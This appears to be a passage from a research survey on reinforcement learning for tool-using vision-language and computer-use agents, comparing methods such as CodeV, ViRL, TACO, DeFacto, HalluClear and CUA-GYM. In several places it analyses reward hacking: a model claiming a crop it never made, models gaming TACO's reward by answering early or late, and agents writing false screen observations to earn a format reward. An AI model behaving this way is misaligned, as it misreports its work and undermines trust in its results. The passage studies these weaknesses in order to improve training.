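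The table shows accuracy and the share of all questions that a model answered correctly with at least one relevant crop. HR-Bench-8K uses very high-resolution images.

| Model | V\*, correct | V\*, correct with a relevant crop | HR-Bench-8K, correct | HR-Bench-8K, correct with a relevant crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 84.8% | 49.7% | 69.1% | 6.7% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 79.6% | 34.1% | 68.5% | 7.6% |
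| Thyme | 82.7% | 7.0% | 71.2% | 1.2% |
| CodeV | 84.8% | 68.0% | 71.3% | 13.3% |

CodeV and DeepEyes were equally accurate on V\*, although CodeV cropped relevant regions much more often. Thyme scored low because it called a visual tool in fewer than 10% of its attempts. It often wrote about a "cropped image" it had never made.

The improvement in relevance is partly expected, since the training reward and the later test use almost the same criterion for each crop. The reward had a smaller effect on accuracy. Compared with the accuracy-only version, it raised the average from 67.5% to 69.7% on perception benchmarks and from 51.2% to 54.2% on reasoning benchmarks. On V\*, the difference was four questions out of 191.

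CodeV also leaves part of the credit problem unsolved. It scores each call separately but averages the scores and applies one advantage to the whole attempt. If an attempt contains a useless crop and a good one, training makes both more likely or both less likely.

### Sending the credit to the call

Visual rationale learning (ViRL), the method in *From Illusion to Intention*, adjusts the credit for each zoom according to how well the model's rectangle matches the relevant region, which must already be marked in the training pictures. The match is the area the two rectangles share divided by the total area they cover. A zoom earns a reward if the match is above a threshold and a penalty if it is below.

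ViRL then adjusts the advantage for the zoom itself based on its placement. In a successful attempt, a well-placed zoom gets extra credit and a badly placed one gets less. In a failed attempt, a badly placed zoom gets a larger penalty and a well-placed one gets a smaller penalty.

A threshold of 0.5 penalised most early zooms, and the model stopped zooming. A threshold of 0.2 rewarded loosely placed zooms, and only 75.5% of them hit the evidence. ViRL starts with a lenient threshold and tightens it as the model improves. On V\*, this raised the share of zooms that hit the evidence from 28.2% to 87.3% and cut the average number of zooms per question from 2.65 to 1.04. But Wang and colleagues point out that one zoom per question is still too many if the model could answer many of the questions without zooming.

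TACO works without marked regions. It interrupts the model just before the tool call and makes it answer, then makes it answer again after it has received the result and reasoned about it. Each answer scores 1 if it is right, −1 if it is wrong and 0 if there is no valid answer. The value of the call is the difference:

$$\Delta=r(a_{\text{after}})-r(a_{\text{before}})$$

If the model says "leather" before zooming in on a rubber glove and "rubber" afterwards, $\Delta$ is 2. TACO rewards a high $\Delta$ directly, with a small weight, and also uses $\Delta$ to decide which parts of the attempt share the credit or blame for the final answer:

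| Before the call | After the call | $\Delta$ | Where the credit or blame goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 2 | The whole attempt |
| Right | Wrong | −2 | The call and the reasoning after it |
| Right | Right | 0 | The reasoning before the call |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | The reasoning before the call |

Training therefore doesn't reward a tool call for an answer the model already had. It also doesn't penalize a failed call on a hard question, so that the model keeps trying the tool on such questions.

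Rewarding the difference between the two scores also stops the model from cheating by writing its answer early, since an early answer raises both scores and adds nothing to the reward. When Feng and colleagues rewarded the sum instead, the model could increase its reward this way, and average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 72.0% to 67.5%.

A model might still be able to raise $\Delta$ with the opposite trick, though, by leaving its answer open, or getting it wrong, until after the call.

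A positive $\Delta$ also doesn't show that the crop itself helped, because $\Delta$ measures the combined effect of the call, the returned image and the reasoning that follows, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. TACO could therefore reward the kind of improvement that DeepEyes got even from irrelevant crops. Visual Evidence Gain subtracts that improvement.

TACO, trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged 68.1% on 12 benchmarks, compared with 63.7% for PyVision-RL, the best of the other tool-using models compared. It was also faster on V\*, taking 2.3 seconds per question to PyVision-RL's 3.6. Feng and colleagues attribute the speed to fewer unnecessary tool calls.

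### How much of the gain comes from the tool

A model can get better at a visual task during tool training without getting better at using the tool. To separate the two, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, tested models throughout training, both with and without a crop-and-zoom tool. They divided the improvement as follows:

$$\text{gain with the tool}=\text{gain without the tool}+\text{change in the tool's benefit}$$

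In an invented example, a model's accuracy rises from 62% to 80% with a tool and from 60% to 75% without it. The tool's benefit grows from 2 points to 5, and this growth accounts for 3 of the 18 points gained with the tool. The model gains the other 15 even without the tool.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had not been trained with this tool before, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which had. Across six benchmarks, most of the improvement also appeared when the models worked without the tool. When Ma and colleagues measured the tool's effect separately, they found that training mainly reduced the errors it caused, including those made when the model never called the tool but did worse because the prompt offered one. Training did little to help the tool correct answers that the model would otherwise have got wrong. They conclude that the models learned to "coexist safely with tools rather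 than master them".

ViRL's own results fit this finding. Its starting model scored 71.4% on V\*. Training with the answer reward alone raised the score to 87.6%, even though the model stopped zooming, and the full method reached 90.4%. A model that no longer zoomed therefore achieved about 85% of the full method's gain, and the remaining gain amounts to about five questions.

The tool may still have been useful during training. Practice with enlarged details might teach a model to see more in the original picture, and that improvement would be counted as a gain without the tool. Testing this would require a training run that never had the tool.

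The same caution applies to TACO. It scored 13.2 points higher on V\* than the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but that gain includes everything it learned from worked examples and from practice on the training questions. Testing the trained model with its tool switched off would show how much of the gain depends on having the tool, and giving it irrelevant crops would show how much depends on what the tool returns.

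### Replacing the observation after training

Hou and colleagues ran a replacement test on CodeV using the V\* questions. They blacked out the returned images, replaced them with noise or with crops from elsewhere in the picture, or removed them. The table shows how often each part of the model's behaviour changed, as a range across the four versions.

| Model | Reasoning changed | Later tool calls changed | Final answer changed |
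|---|---|---|---|
| CodeV | 79–90% | 24–51% | 8–10% |
| DeepEyes | 3–6% | 0–1% | 5–6% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 17–40% | 3–18% | 1–4% |

CodeV clearly reacted to what the tool returned. It often tried another crop or returned to the original picture, which is a sensible response to a broken image. But its final answers were only slightly more sensitive to the tool's output than DeepEyes' were. When the crops came from elsewhere in the picture, CodeV changed its answer on about 17 of the 191 questions and DeepEyes on about ten.

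Hou and colleagues credit the tool reward for CodeV's greater sensitivity. They may be right, but the three models were also trained on different data, and the test didn't include the accuracy-only version of CodeV. Running the same test on that version would come much closer to testing the outcome-only hypothesis.

Xu, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *DeFacto*, made altered images part of the training itself. Their model gives the coordinates of the regions it relies on, then its reasoning and its answer. For a question such as "What does his shirt say?", it trains on three versions of the picture:

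- In the original picture, the model should select the shirt and read it.
- With the shirt hidden, it should answer "unknown".
- With irrelevant regions hidden, it should still read the shirt. This stops it from learning to answer "unknown" whenever part of a picture is covered.

The reward penalizes the agent for guessing when the evidence is hidden, and it penalizes correct guesses more than wrong ones. An outcome-only reward would instead score correct guesses higher.

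Xu and colleagues tested the trained DeFacto model on 1,500 questions with human-marked evidence. When they hid that evidence, DeFacto correctly declined to answer 64.1% of the time, compared with 46.1% for GRIT and 33.1% for DeepEyes. When they replaced the whole picture, the figures were 61.4%, 46.3% and 40.3%. DeFacto had been trained to answer "unknown" when evidence was hidden, so its lead in the first test is unsurprising. Replacing the picture is a somewhat harder test of whether it had learned a general rule, and DeFacto still answered almost four in ten of those questions.

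Declining to answer when evidence is missing is also easier than accepting evidence that contradicts a prior expectation. A model could learn to say "unknown" when a banana is hidden and still call a blue banana yellow. On VLind-Bench, which includes pictures that contradict common knowledge, ViRL scored 76.1% and its starting model 67.4%. The gain is encouraging, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it came from rewarding well-placed zooms.

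The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 92.0% on DocVQA, a test of reading documents. DeFacto's full training method raised this to 94.0%, but training without the rewards for declining and for selecting the right regions lowered it to 85.4%. Of the 8.6 points these rewards appear to add, 6.6 therefore came from avoiding damage done by the rest of the training.

### Rewarding a written observation of the screen

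*HalluClear*, from April 2026, applies step-by-step training to agents that operate screens. It starts from a classification of their errors:

| Perception | Reasoning |
|---|---|
| Misreading the overall state of the screen | Ignoring an instruction |
| Inventing an element | Contradicting the history, or acting against its own reasoning |
| Getting an element's appearance or function wrong | Drawing a faulty inference |
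| Getting the relation between elements wrong | Inventing a fact |

If a backup switch is already on, an agent that reads it as off makes a perception error, while one that writes "backup is already on" and clicks it anyway makes a reasoning error. An error counts as a hallucination only if the agent could have made a better choice with the information it had. A wrong guess about a formula hidden behind a spreadsheet cell, for example, might not count.

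To measure these errors, experts first label a set of agent responses. Vision-language models then try to find the errors in that set, and only the models that do well enough may judge other agents' responses. Each judge's accuracy appears alongside the hallucination rate it reports, so readers can see how much to trust it. A judge that does well on the expert set may still misjudge an unfamiliar agent.

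To make agents act on what they perceive, *HalluClear* trains them to follow a fixed order at each step. They write what they observe, relate it to the task, decide and act, then check their decision and summarise the step. Agents first train on examples written by a stronger model, then GRPO rewards responses that follow this format and choose the right action. Each action gets its own score, so the reward reflects the choice made at that step.

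*HalluClear* reports that training on only 9,000 samples reduced agents' hallucinations and helped them find the right place to click. On ScreenSpot-V2, a test of locating screen elements from a description, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 77.2% to 86.6%, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which already specialised in operating screens, from 86.6% to 88.4%. On the harder ScreenSpot-Pro, they gained 8.7 and 4.9 points, respectively.

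The format reward checks only whether the agent wrote an observation, so an agent can earn it by writing "the switch is off" without looking, even if the switch is on. The agent loses the action reward only when the false observation leads to a wrong action. If nine in ten switches are off, as in the earlier example, guessing "off" will usually earn both rewards.

A screen version of DeFacto's training would address this more directly. The agent would get the same instruction each time, but would have to leave the switch alone if it was already on, click it if it was off, and look for more information if it was hidden. The agent couldn't earn the reward in all three cases by making the same guess each time.

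### Several actions between screenshots

Reinforcement learning can also change how often an agent looks. Wang, Lu and colleagues (*CUA-GYM*, 2026) built 32,112 computer tasks across 110 applications and simulated websites, each with a program that checks the result. Training on some of these tasks raised their larger Qwen3.5 model's score on OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks, from 62.2% to 72.6%, and their smaller model's score from 54.5% to 62.1%.

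The smaller model also learned to send several actions at once, although it was not directly rewarded for doing so. During reinforcement learning, its tool calls per turn rose from about one to between 1.4 and 1.9, and its attempts became 33–45% shorter with no loss of performance. The researchers attribute the change to the step limit. Attempts that finish in time receive a higher reward than those that run out of steps, so training favours agents that do more in each turn.

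Using fewer turns saves time because each turn requires another response from the model. But the agent may not have found shorter ways to do the tasks. Taking the same number of actions at 1.4 to 1.9 per turn, instead of one, would by itself cut the number of turns by 29–47%, about the reduction the researchers observed. In that case, the agent mainly lost pauses between actions, when it could have looked at a new screenshot.

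The agent would typically click "File", "Export" and "PDF" in one turn without checking the screen between clicks, which rarely matters because those menus nearly always open as expected. The researchers inspected its attempts and found that it did not batch actions whose results depended on a network response or on a dialog it needed to read. This suggests that it had learned roughly when it could safely act without looking.

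The reward protects only weakly against mistakes in that judgement because it checks only the final state of the computer. The researchers acknowledge that a clean edit and a destructive series of actions score the same if they end in the same state. An agent that accidentally deletes a file and then recreates it can still earn the full reward. A precautionary screenshot uses up a step and adds to the reward only if it prevents a failure that the final check would catch.

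The later clicks in a batch depend on what the agent expects the screen to show. To test whether training had removed a useful check, experimenters could run the model on the same tasks before and after reinforcement learning, making a warning appear after the first click. They would count how many of the remaining clicks land on the warning and record what those clicks do.
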